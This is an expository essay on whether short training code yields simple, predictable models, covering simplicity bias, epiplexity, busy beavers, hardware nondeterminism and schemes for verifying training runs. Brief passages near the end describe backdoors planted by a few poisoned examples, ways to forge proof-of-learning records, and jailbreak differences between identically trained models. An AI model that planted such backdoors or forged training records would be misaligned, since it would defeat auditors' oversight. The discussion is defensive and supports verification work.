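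This supports part of the case for simplicity, since a network doesn't use all the complexity its weights allow. But the preference is for simple functions among those that fit the data. With more training examples, the complexity of the functions the networks found clustered more closely around that of the target. The data therefore determines how complex the result has to be, and a function that predicts human writing has to cover many unrelated facts. Mingard and colleagues studied small networks, and they expect that other preferences, which arise from how the weights are updated, also matter a lot in large models such as GPT-4.

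In *Simple versus Short*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet objects to equating simplicity with short description. Murfet considers a Bayesian learner, which weighs all possible settings by how well they fit the data. The theory of such learners measures a network's complexity by its learning coefficient, which depends on how much the weights can vary without making the predictions worse. Murfet's example is a machine that sometimes misreads a symbol of its own program. Of two programs that have the same length and fit the data equally well, the learner favors the one that still gives the right answer after a misreading. A program can gain this robustness by repeating a calculation several times and taking the majority answer, which is not the simplest way to do it. Murfet adds that nobody yet understands how this theory relates to the way people train networks in practice.

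A later paper from a project that Murfet led, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025), proves that the learning coefficient determines the length of a code, provided that sender and receiver share the network's architecture. A solution has a short code if many settings of the weights produce nearly the same predictions, because the sender can then specify the weights roughly. For example, suppose the loss may rise by at most one millionth. If an error in a weight raises the loss by the square of that error, the weight must be specified to within one thousandth, which takes about 10 bits. A weight that doesn't affect the loss takes none. "Simple" here means simple for that architecture, and another architecture could rank the same functions differently.

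The paper compares the estimated learning coefficient with practical compression on the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion weights. Compression here meant rounding the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by a set amount. Over much of training, the coarsest rounding within that limit tracked the estimated learning coefficient almost perfectly. The coefficient rose and the models became harder to compress as they learned from more data, although the training program stayed the same length.

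### Short predictors and complex sequences

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg examined whether a short program could be a powerful predictor. He considered endless sequences of zeros and ones that some program can generate. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next digit, and it learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have complexity of at least about n, even with unlimited data and computing time.

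The proof constructs a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier digits. A predictor that always guesses a repeat of the last digit, for instance, gets the sequence 101010… wrong at every step. The program that generates the sequence consists of the predictor plus a few instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Every short predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence, and only a complex one can succeed on all sequences up to a high complexity. Legg also showed that, above a complexity on the order of 1,000 bits, mathematicians could never prove that a particular predictor has this ability.

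The online essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* applies the theorem to language models. The program that trains a transformer is fairly simple, but the trained model that people use is highly complex and can pick up many kinds of pattern from the text it is given. The essay concludes that an elegant learning algorithm may not improve safety once it has turned into something that looks like noise.

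The theorem supports that conclusion less firmly than it seems to, because it applies only to predictors that can learn every sequence up to some complexity, and nobody has shown that a language model can do this. Legg also proved that short predictors can learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, a program that always guesses zero will eventually be right every time on a sequence of a billion random digits followed by endless zeros. Another of Legg's short predictors tries all programs up to a growing length. Given enough time, it can learn any sequence that a program can generate reasonably fast, which presumably includes most of what people would want to predict. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a short program that learns a great deal from data.

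But Legg's short predictor stays short only because it rereads the entire sequence before each guess. A trained language model no longer has its training data, so everything it needs from that data must be in its weights.

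## Can a short program produce something that is hard to predict?

Some game-playing programs learn without outside data, which makes them the strongest case for the claim that a short program produces a simple network. The best known is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). It started from random play with only the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Within 24 hours it played all three at a superhuman level.

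AlphaZero learns by playing against itself, like the Go network in Lillicrap and Kording's example. It chooses each move by searching possible continuations, guided by its network's estimates. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that it needed about 44 million games, or nine hours of training, to beat Stockfish, then the best chess program. The same method works for each game, but the survey *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess can't play Go well. Replacing one short set of rules with another produces a network with different abilities.

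### Where AlphaZero's strategy comes from

Finzi and colleagues ask where the information in AlphaZero's weights comes from. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, and the training algorithm is a short program, but the network has tens of millions of weights, which hold megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the values of pieces.

The weights have a low Kolmogorov complexity, as they do in any network that learns only from self-play. If the code is as long as nanochat's and the network has 20 million weights of 16 bits each, the code's length limits the complexity to less than 1% of the size of the stored weights. Their Shannon entropy is zero, because entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome and a program with a known seed has only one possible outcome.

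Both measures assume an observer with unlimited computing time, who would not need AlphaZero because a short program can play perfect chess by a method called minimax. The program lists every possible sequence of legal moves to the end of the game, then works backwards, assuming that each player always picks the best move available. This is easy for tic-tac-toe, but the time it takes grows exponentially with the size of the board, and nobody could finish the calculation for chess. People with ordinary computers need the trained weights because the weights replace most of that calculation.

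### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues therefore define information for an observer with a time limit, T. They consider every program P that can give a probability to any possible data X, and also generate samples, within that time. From these programs they choose

P* = the P that minimizes |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits. The second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with the program's probabilities. The two parts of the minimum have separate names:

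epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Epiplexity measures the structure the observer can find in the data, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random. Suppose adding a spelling rule to the program takes 100 bits and saves one bit in each of 10,000 sentences. The best program includes the rule, so the rule counts toward epiplexity. If it saved only 50 bits in total, the best program would leave it out.

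A million fair coin flips have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits but almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program can give each side a probability of one half. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little of either. Data has high epiplexity only if it contains many separate regularities, each of which saves more bits than are needed to describe it.

No one can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate these quantities by training networks of many sizes. They measure each network's length with the prequential or requential code and look for the smallest total at each level of computation. The estimates depend on how well they choose the networks and settings.

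How much there is to learn from data also depends on what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies epiplexity to markets, gives the example of a simulator that generates financial crises. A model that receives only the simulated prices has a lot to learn from them, but the epiplexity can collapse if the model also receives the simulator's code.

### Three rules of the same length

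Finzi and colleagues tested these ideas on elementary cellular automata, which are among the simplest programs. Each automaton is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 possible rules.

The experiment used rows of 64 cells. The researchers ran each automaton for 1,000 steps from a random row to get realistic starting rows. They then trained transformers of various sizes to predict the row 48 steps later, and estimated the information in 100 million tokens of these later rows.

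| Rule | New value of a cell | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | the opposite of its left neighbor | fell quickly to its minimum | low | low |
| 30 | its left neighbor's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbor is 1 | did not improve | maximal | almost none |
| 54 | its own value, flipped if either neighbor is 1 | kept falling slowly with more computation | medium | high |

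Rule 15 is easy to predict because it has a shortcut. Each step moves the row one place to the right and flips every value. After 48 steps the flips cancel out, so if the ends of the row are joined, the result is the starting row moved 48 places to the right. The networks found no such shortcut for rule 30 and did no better than guessing. Rule 54 produces patterns that are partly predictable, and the networks kept finding more of them.

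The three programs have the same length, so length can't explain the difference. But rule 30 is hard to predict only under certain conditions. Anyone who knows the rule can calculate the final row with 48 × 64 = 3,072 simple updates, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second. The networks had to predict that row directly, with at most nine layers of calculation.

People who have AlphaZero's code are in a similar position, except that running the program takes far more computation. Once they have run it, they can learn how the trained network plays by testing it, which means they are examining the finished model.

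### Randomness from a short seed

Under a standard assumption, mathematicians can prove that one kind of short program, called a pseudorandom generator, produces unpredictable output. It stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits. It is secure if no fast program can tell its output from truly random bits noticeably better than by guessing, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k.

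Let ε be the largest advantage over guessing that any fast program can have. Finzi and colleagues prove that for fast observers

n − 2 − nε < time-bounded entropy ≤ n + c

epiplexity ≤ c + nε

Suppose a generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity is not much higher, because a short program and the seed reproduce it. To a fast observer without the seed, the output contains about a million bits of randomness and almost no structure. The proof of this assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptography relies on this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

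Training programs use generators of this kind. Finzi and colleagues mention JAX, a machine learning library that produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key. A short program can therefore fill a network with starting weights that nobody could guess without the seed.

This kind of unpredictability is much simpler than AlphaZero's play. About half of a good generator's bits will be ones, even though nobody can predict the next bit. Proofs about structure are much weaker than those about unpredictability. Finzi and colleagues show only that some data sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. This guarantees very little, since the base-2 logarithm of a billion is about 30. The evidence that short programs can produce a lot of structure comes from experiments and from examples such as AlphaZero.

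### When a model needs a longer program than its source

In a second experiment with rule 54, the networks had to predict the row after 64 steps. Some predicted it directly, while others first wrote out every fourth row, so each prediction covered only four steps.

With little computation, the direct networks gave the shortest total description of the data, and their epiplexity at first rose with more computation. Finzi and colleagues think these networks were learning about gliders, which are small patterns that move along the row, and what happens when they collide. These facts help a network predict the result without working through every step, but they take more bits to describe than the eight-bit rule. Above a certain amount of computation, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows gave a shorter total description, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. These networks had probably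 learned the rule itself and were applying it repeatedly.

A model with limited computing power can need a longer program than the one that generated its data. With enough computing power, it could use the shorter program instead, but Finzi and colleagues expect this to be unusual. A short program that simulated the laws of physics might in principle predict natural data, but no real computer could run it for long enough, so models of such data normally learn more structure as they get more computation.

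Hiding part of the input can have a similar effect. In another test, networks predicted four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells, but the researchers hid up to five of the starting values. The computation needed to reach the best possible loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden values, as it would if the networks tried every combination of those values and rejected the ones that didn't fit. The program that made the data didn't have to do this, because it had the full starting row. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery, an example they take from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. The author can choose the murderer before writing the book, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer must work out who it is from the clues.

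### Logical depth

In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a way to measure how much computation went into an object. Its logical depth is the time that a nearly shortest program takes to print it. More exactly, for a string x and a chosen margin of s bits,

depth_s(x) = the shortest running time of any program that prints x and is at most s bits longer than the shortest such program

Without the limit on length, a program could contain the whole string and print it immediately. The margin s prevents the result from depending on whether a slow program is a single bit shorter than a fast one.

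Depth measures how long something takes to make, not how random it looks. A course from Complexity Explorer explains that trivial and random objects both have low depth. A loop quickly produces a string of zeros. The shortest program for a random string just contains the string, so it also finishes quickly. Pseudorandom strings are shallow too, because the generator and the seed produce them quickly, even though an observer without the seed can't predict them.

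AlphaZero's weights are probably deep, meaning that no short program can produce them quickly. The shortest known program that produces them repeats the training, which takes millions of games. A program could print them quickly from a stored list, but it would be many times longer. Nobody has proved that a short, fast program doesn't exist.

In a later text, Bennett distinguishes a system that is capable of complex behavior from one in which the behavior has actually occurred. AlphaZero's code is capable of producing strong play before anyone runs it, but the strategy exists only after training. If the weights are deep, getting them from the code requires a long computation. But finding out whether the weights have a certain property may not require computing them.

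### What Rice's theorem does and does not rule out

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that if a property depends only on a program's behavior, and some programs have the property while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it. A program's behavior here means whether it stops and what it outputs for each input.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops. Suppose somebody had a perfect checker for the property "never prints an offensive word". To find out whether some program M stops, they could write a new program that runs M without printing anything and then prints an offensive word. The new program prints the word only if M stops, so the checker's answer would reveal whether M stops. Since Turing showed that no method can do this for every M, the perfect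 checker can't exist.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but someone may still be able to prove a property of one particular program. People sometimes take the theorem to mean much more. For example, InternetUA's news article *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The Limit of Superintelligence", 2026) concludes that no AI could ever fully check another AI and guarantee that it behaves safely, which the theorem doesn't imply.

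A trained network is also much more limited than a program in general. It takes inputs of limited length, stores its numbers with limited precision and always finishes after a fixed number of operations. In principle, a computer could check any such network by running it on every possible input, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a perfect checker for these networks.

Checking a network on every possible input is impractical because there are too many inputs. Microgpt has about 1.7 × 10²¹ possible inputs, each the beginning of a name and up to 15 letters long. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 55,000 years. Olmo 3 accepts inputs of about 65,000 tokens. Even if there were only 1,000 different tokens, the number of possible inputs of that length would have about 195,000 digits. A practical check would need a proof that covers many inputs at once, and Rice's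 theorem doesn't determine whether such a proof exists for a particular network.

The theorem does apply to a tool meant to determine, for any training program, how the resulting model will behave. It also applies to programs that combine a model with unlimited memory and running time. In both cases, a tool that sometimes answers "unknown" can still be useful.

### Short programs with long proofs

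Researchers have studied very short programs most thoroughly through the busy beaver problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. It uses Turing machines, a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along an endless tape of 0s and 1s. The machine has a few states, and at each step its current state and the symbol under the head determine what it writes, which way the head moves and which state comes next. The problem is to find the most steps that a machine with a given number of states can take before it stops, if it starts on a tape of all 0s.

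This is the complete program of the five-state winner:

| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, state B | write 1, go left, state C |
| B | write 1, go right, state C | write 1, go right, state B |
| C | write 1, go right, state D | write 0, go left, state E |
| D | write 1, go left, state A | write 1, go left, state D |
| E | stop | write 0, go left, state A |

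The rule table of any five-state, two-symbol Turing machine fits in 44 bits, which is less than the 64-bit seed of a training run. One such machine, started on a blank tape, runs for 47,176,870 steps and then stops. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found it in 1989, but it was not until 2024 that an online group of mostly amateur researchers proved that no other machine of this size runs longer and still stops. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which a computer has checked.

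The hard part was showing that the other machines never stop. The proof covers 181,385,789 machines, and general methods settled all but 13 of them. Each of the 13 needed its own proof, and the one for Skelet #17 is almost 7,000 lines long. Another of the 13, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it starts to repeat itself, so someone watching it run would see no sign of a pattern for far longer than the age of the universe.

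The six-state problem is still unsolved, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. The current record-holding machine runs for so many steps that nobody could physically write out the number in standard notation, according to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025). In February 2026, researchers had 1,214 six-state machines left to settle, down from 1,314 a month earlier, according to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly research update, *TMBR* (2026).

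A machine named Antihydra fits in 56 bits, but no one has proved whether it ever stops. Its behavior depends on a simple sequence that starts at 8. An even number x is followed by 3x/2, and an odd number by (3x − 1)/2, so the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40. Antihydra stops only if the sequence has, at some point, produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A calculation that treats odd and even as random puts the chance of this at about 1 in 10^224,000,000. Almost everyone who studies the machine expects it to run forever, but Blanchard and colleagues believe this will be very hard to prove.

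For some short programs, a given set of axioms cannot prove whether the program ever stops. Researchers have built a 748-state Turing machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and stops if it finds one. Its table takes about 17,000 bits, about a quarter the length of microgpt's code. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that nobody can prove this from the axioms. In November 2026, a contributor to the field used ChatGPT 6 Astra to find a 192-state machine that does the same for another theory, New Foundations, according to a wiki entry quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026).

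There is also a general reason why a short program can need a long proof that it runs forever. Suppose every program that runs forever had a proof of this no longer than some limit, and a formula could calculate that limit from the program's length. A computer could then check every possible proof up to the limit. If none proved that the program runs forever, the program would have to stop eventually. The computer could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

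Training programs don't have the particular difficulty of the busy beaver problem, because they stop after a set number of steps, so anyone with enough computing power can run one to the end. The busy beaver problem shows only that a program's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove things about the program.

### Short programs that are easy to reason about

Defenders of the argument from simplicity can reply that most of the five-state machines were easy to analyze. General methods determined whether more than 99.99999% of them halt. These methods also show how to prove something about a program without predicting its output in detail.

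Almost all of them look for a set of situations that includes the machine's starting point, that the machine can't leave, and in which it never stops. Suppose a machine writes a 1 and moves right whenever it reads a 0, and stops only if it reads a 1. At the start, the cell under the head and all the cells to its right contain 0. This is still true after every step, so the machine never reads a 1 and never stops. The proof doesn't have to follow the machine step by step. The set can also include many situations that never arise, so researchers don't need to know exactly what the machine will do.

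Similar reasoning works for much larger programs. AlphaZero's search considers only moves that the rules of chess allow, so it will never move a rook diagonally, whatever its weights are. A programmer can confirm this from the code without knowing anything about AlphaZero's strategy. Similarly, some properties of trained models follow from the training procedure.

The reply is strongest for properties that hold for all possible weights, such as the rule about rooks. Whether AlphaZero will overlook a sacrifice in a particular position depends on what it learned from millions of games, and nobody knows how to work that out from the code without repeating the training. You also can't tell from a program's length alone which of its properties will be easy to prove. The 13 Turing machines that needed their own proofs had five states, the same number as the millions that computers settled automatically.

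## Do the same code and data always produce the same model?

The same code and data usually don't produce the same model, because the weights also depend on the random seed and the hardware. Someone with enough computers could repeat AlphaZero's training to see whether it overlooks a particular sacrifice, but the result would apply to the original network only if both networks had the same weights.

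The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, and a developer can easily control it by recording and reusing it. The hardware also affects the result, though less obviously, through the order in which it adds numbers.

### Why the order of addition matters

A 32-bit floating-point number, a common format for calculations, has 24 binary digits of precision. It can represent every whole number up to about 16.8 million. Above that it has gaps, and around 100 million the numbers it can represent are 8 apart. A computer that adds 1 to 100,000,000 in this format has to round the result back to 100,000,000. The same three numbers can therefore give two different answers:

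(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In training, adding numbers in a different order usually changes only the last digits of the result. But almost every operation in a network involves long sums, and graphics chips split each sum among many units working at once. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes several things that affect the order. Each chip adds up its own share before the chips combine their totals, so using four chips instead of two changes the result. The software may also time several kernels (small programs that each carry out one operation) and pick the fastest, and different kernels add in different orders. Some kernels use atomic additions, in which each unit adds its number to a shared total as soon as it is ready. The order then depends on which unit finishes first, so even two runs on the same machine with the same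 seed can differ.

Less precise number formats make training cheaper but increase these differences. When Rhyner and colleagues split a language model across four chips instead of two, 18 times as many predicted tokens changed with a 4-bit format as with the more common 16-bit format.

### How small differences grow

In a network with two weights, a tiny difference at the start of training can become a large one. Suppose the network predicts w₁ × w₂ × x, and the data is again one example where x is 2 and the right answer is 6. The loss is zero whenever the two weights multiply to 3. Gradient descent with small steps raises both weights to about 1.73 if they start at 0.001, and lowers both to about −1.73 if they start at −0.001. The difference in each weight grows from 0.002 to almost 3.5. The same small change at the end of training would make hardly any difference, because the weights have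 already settled near one solution.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in networks that recognize objects in pictures. They made two copies of a network, changed one slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order, without any hardware noise. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to send the copies to different solutions. The same small changes had much less effect when made after only 0.5% of the training, and by the halfway point only changes about a tenth the size of the starting weights still mattered. Unlike at the start of the two-weight example, the distance between the copies didn't grow exponentially.

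Kwok and colleagues tested whether two copies had reached different solutions by mixing the copies' weights in various proportions and measuring the loss of each mixture. A high loss alone can't show that the networks behave differently. In the two-weight example, the two solutions make exactly the same predictions, but the point halfway between them has both weights at zero, so it predicts 0 and has a loss of 36. The researchers therefore also tried reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other. This did not lower the loss of the mixture, and the copies' internal responses to the same pictures also differed. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the networks had probably learned different functions, although a better way of matching the neurons might still exist.

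Networks that had been pretrained for a long time were much more stable when trained on a new task, but some language models became less stable with more pretraining.

Training can also erase differences in the starting point. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) varied the typical size of the starting weights in an image network. With plain gradient descent and a low learning rate, accuracy on new pictures ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest, even though every network got more than 99% of its training pictures right. With Adam, the update rule that microgpt uses, the range was only 4.3 percentage points. A well-tuned version of gradient descent removed the difference completely. How much the starting point affects accuracy therefore depends on the program and its settings. Even networks with the same accuracy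 can make different mistakes.

### How much the finished models differ

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) tested how much the seed matters for language models. They trained 45 new models, using nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. With one existing model at each size, they had ten models per size that shared the same code, settings and collection of text. Models of the same size had similar average accuracy, except for seeds 3 and 4 of the largest size. Those two had sudden jumps in the loss during training and ended with clearly lower scores.

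Models with similar scores still gave different answers to many individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two models always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. Models trained with different seeds had a kappa of about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means two models agree on about 62% of the questions.

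Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five of the seeds at each size through training. They compared the models' predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the quantity that also determines the length of a requential code, and found four phases:

1. Until about step 16, every model gives all tokens nearly the same probability.
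2. From step 16 to step 256, the models become more alike. They learn how common each token is but make little use of the context.
3. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they quickly grow apart as they start to use the context, each in its own way.
4. After that they slowly become more alike again. Larger models do so faster, while the smallest end up about as far apart as they began.

The loss falls throughout, so in the third phase the models get better at predicting text while becoming less alike. They differ most on rare tokens, where their predictions end up further apart than before training. A test of one model's rare behavior may therefore not apply to another model trained with the same code and data. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that models with the same training fail on different safety tests, even when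 they share a seed.

### Whether randomness makes a model more complex

Randomness in training adds very little information to the weights when the seed is recorded, though people who think the finished model is complex often argue that it must add a lot that is in neither the code nor the data. The seed took up only 64 bits in the ledger, and the program can regenerate all the starting weights from it. Choosing between seeds also adds very little. If a developer trains 100 models and keeps the best one, it takes fewer than seven bits to identify it.

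A random seed makes the trained model harder to predict but adds little to the length of the model's description. For example, nobody could have predicted from the seed numbers 3 and 4 that those two PolyPythias runs would go wrong.

Hardware can change the trained model in ways that nobody records. Eight units that add to a shared total as they finish can do so in 40,320 different orders, and the order can affect how the total is rounded. Recording the order takes about 15 bits. A training run includes so many sums that a complete record could be far longer than the file of weights. The record wouldn't need to be complete, because many orders give the same rounded result, and a developer can always store the final weights instead. But the short descriptions in the ledger rely on repeating the training exactly. A requential code of one bit per weight works only if the sender and receiver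 get the same student after every step. If their chips round differently, the receiver may rebuild a different network.

### What exact reproduction takes

Engineers can remove these effects, but the program then runs more slowly. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism from reproducibility. A deterministic computation gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. A reproducible one also gives that result, bit for bit, on other kinds of hardware.

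For determinism, the units have to add their numbers in a fixed order, so some must wait. *DASH* (2026) reports that this can reduce speed by up to 37.9% in a widely used program for attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to each other. Better scheduling made the slowest part of that calculation up to 1.28 times as fast. Deterministic training is becoming standard practice in industry despite the slowdown, according to *DASH*.

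Batch size can also change the result, because many kernels split up a sum differently for different batch sizes. To prevent this, developers can keep the batch shapes fixed or use batch-invariant kernels, which give the same output for a text no matter what else is in the batch. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that rewriting kernels this way reduces the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20%.

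Batches also affect a model after training, since the same request can get a different answer when the computer is handling other requests alongside it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a test in which a model with 8 billion weights gave identical answers 1,000 times in a row. Making the answers identical at first reduced the model's speed by about 61.5%, but later work brought the loss down to about 34%. The problem also affects training by reinforcement learning, where one program often writes the model's answers and another calculates how likely the model was to write them. If the two programs round differently, the update uses slightly wrong probabilities.

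*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dealing with all of this at full scale, in a leading Chinese model. It reports that the model's kernels are deterministic and batch-invariant in every stage of training and in use, with "minimal performance overhead", and that this helps track down faults in hardware and software.

Getting the same result on different hardware is harder, because chips differ in more than the order of addition. Some multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others round after each operation. Apple's graphics chips replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, but NVIDIA's normally keep them. The same seed also gives different random numbers on different chips, because each maker supplies its own generator. Donaghy and colleagues wrote software that follows the same convention on every chip in each of these cases. It calculates each random number from the seed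 and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how many units share the work.

They used this software to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, on 48 NVIDIA chips in about four weeks. They published the data, the code and a checkpoint (a copy of the state of training) saved every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat any step on an ordinary computer, including an Apple one, and get exactly the same bits. But training took about five times as long as with standard software. Partly for this reason, Open-1B trained on about a tenth as much text as the comparable OLMo 2 1B, and it scores lower on benchmarks.

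Rhyner and colleagues found a method that takes less computation to make 4-bit training reproducible. A 4-bit number in their format has only 15 possible values, and the computer multiplies each group of 32 numbers by a shared scale. Sums of products of such numbers often fit into 24 binary digits without rounding, and a sum without rounding is the same in any order. In their test, 99.2% of the results of matrix multiplications fit. Their software checks many results quickly and calculates the rest by a slower, exact method. In a run of 200 training steps, a model with 8 billion weights was identical on AMD and NVIDIA chips, though a full run would take many thousands of steps.

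Rhyner and colleagues also include a table of the overhead that other methods add to ordinary training, as measured by each method's developers. They put the overhead of deterministic mode in Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training software, at only 2%.

| Method | Results stay identical across | Training time compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | repeated runs with the same setup | 1.02 times |
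| CertiSum | repeated runs, different numbers of chips, AMD and NVIDIA chips | 1.12 to 1.61 times with larger inputs |
| Open-1B | repeated runs, different numbers of chips, ordinary processors, NVIDIA and Apple graphics chips | about 5 times |

### How an outsider can check a training run

A developer may claim that a model came from a certain program and dataset. An outsider could check this by repeating the whole training run. However, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that did this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. Practical methods therefore repeat only parts of the run.

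Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a basic scheme, partly to help the owners of stolen models prove that they had trained them. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and records which examples went into each batch. The verifier picks some of the segments between checkpoints. For each one, the verifier loads the checkpoint at the start, repeats the recorded steps and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end. Because of hardware noise the two rarely match exactly, so the verifier accepts the segment if

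(distance between the repeated and the claimed weights) / (distance the weights moved during the segment) < ε

where ε is a small tolerance.

Other researchers soon found ways to forge these records. For example, a cheat could claim that the finished weights were the random starting weights. Choi and colleagues prevent this by having the developer calculate the seed from a cryptographic hash of the entire dataset. The hash is a short code that changes completely if a single bit of the data changes. The developer also adds a 32-bit number they choose, so they can still try different seeds. Any change to the claimed data then changes the starting weights and the data order, so a cheat can't choose these to support a false record.

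Choi and colleagues also found a test that takes little compute, so a verifier can apply it to every segment. Language models predict a text unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. The verifier can therefore check whether the improvement on each segment's data appears at the right checkpoint. With 1% of the examples, the test takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. But it can't reveal data that the developer left out of the record, because the verifier doesn't have that data. To find it, the verifier has to repeat the segment in which the developer used it.

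Whether the verifier picks the right segment is partly luck. If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the probability of missing every false one is about

(1 − f)^k

Sixty checks will catch at least one false segment about 95% of the time if 5% of the segments are false, but only 6% of the time if one in 1,000 is. This is a serious weakness because a small number of examples can plant a backdoor, hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect backdoors.

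Newer schemes make cheating harder. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer publishes a hash of the checkpoints before anyone knows which segments the verifier will check. The selection uses a random number generated after the hash is published, such as one from the next block of a blockchain. *ReplayAudit* (2026) requires the repeated steps to match exactly rather than within a tolerance, because a cheat could make many small changes that each stay within it. In tests, the steps matched exactly when both sides used matching hardware and software.

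Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine a quick check of every step with a repeat of about 1% of steps. At every step, software on the developer's computers records a fingerprint of the weights, calculated by adding them together in fixed proportions. Altering only a few weights would change the fingerprint. A cheat could alter many weights and preserve it, but the repeated steps would be more likely to catch this. Training a model with 2 billion weights took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The method caught almost all changes to the data that were large enough to matter according to earlier research on poisoned data. Its fast version depends on a small program on the developer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma have to assume that the developer can't tamper with this program.

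People can check Open-1B without relying on a tolerance or on the developer's computers. No one could repeat the whole run on an ordinary machine, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps until they have covered all of them. This would expose even a single false step. But together the volunteers would have to repeat the entire training, which the other schemes avoid.

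Governments might use such checks on each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes repeating segments of training as a way to verify that a country ran the program it declared. To do this, the verifier needs the code, data and weights, which developers want to keep secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore suggests repeating the segments in a data center that both sides trust.

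A check that covers every step proves that a particular program produced the weights from particular data, and that nobody secretly added anything along the way. It doesn't show that the model behaves well. The hospital's X-ray model could pass such a check and still make its mistake about the scanner. Donaghy and colleagues accept that an audit doesn't remove a model's biases, but argue that it lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present. That would be true only if the auditor could tell from the data what the network would learn.

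## What can be guaranteed by examining the training procedure?

An auditor who can't tell from the data what a network will learn can still prove some things about the network from how it was trained. Some of these properties belong to the training procedure alone, so nobody could establish them by examining the weights. Similarly, a winning lottery number doesn't show whether the draw was fair, because a rigged draw could have produced the same number. Inspectors have to examine the machine and the balls. Properties of this kind are the strongest reason to examine the training procedure, and the best-developed example is privacy.

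### Differential privacy

Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word, which is a serious problem if a passage contains somebody's medical history. Differential privacy guards against this by limiting how much any single example can affect the result of training. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, give the standard definition. Let A and B be two datasets that differ in one example. A training procedure that makes random choices is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

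P(Train(A) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(Train(B) ∈ S) + δ

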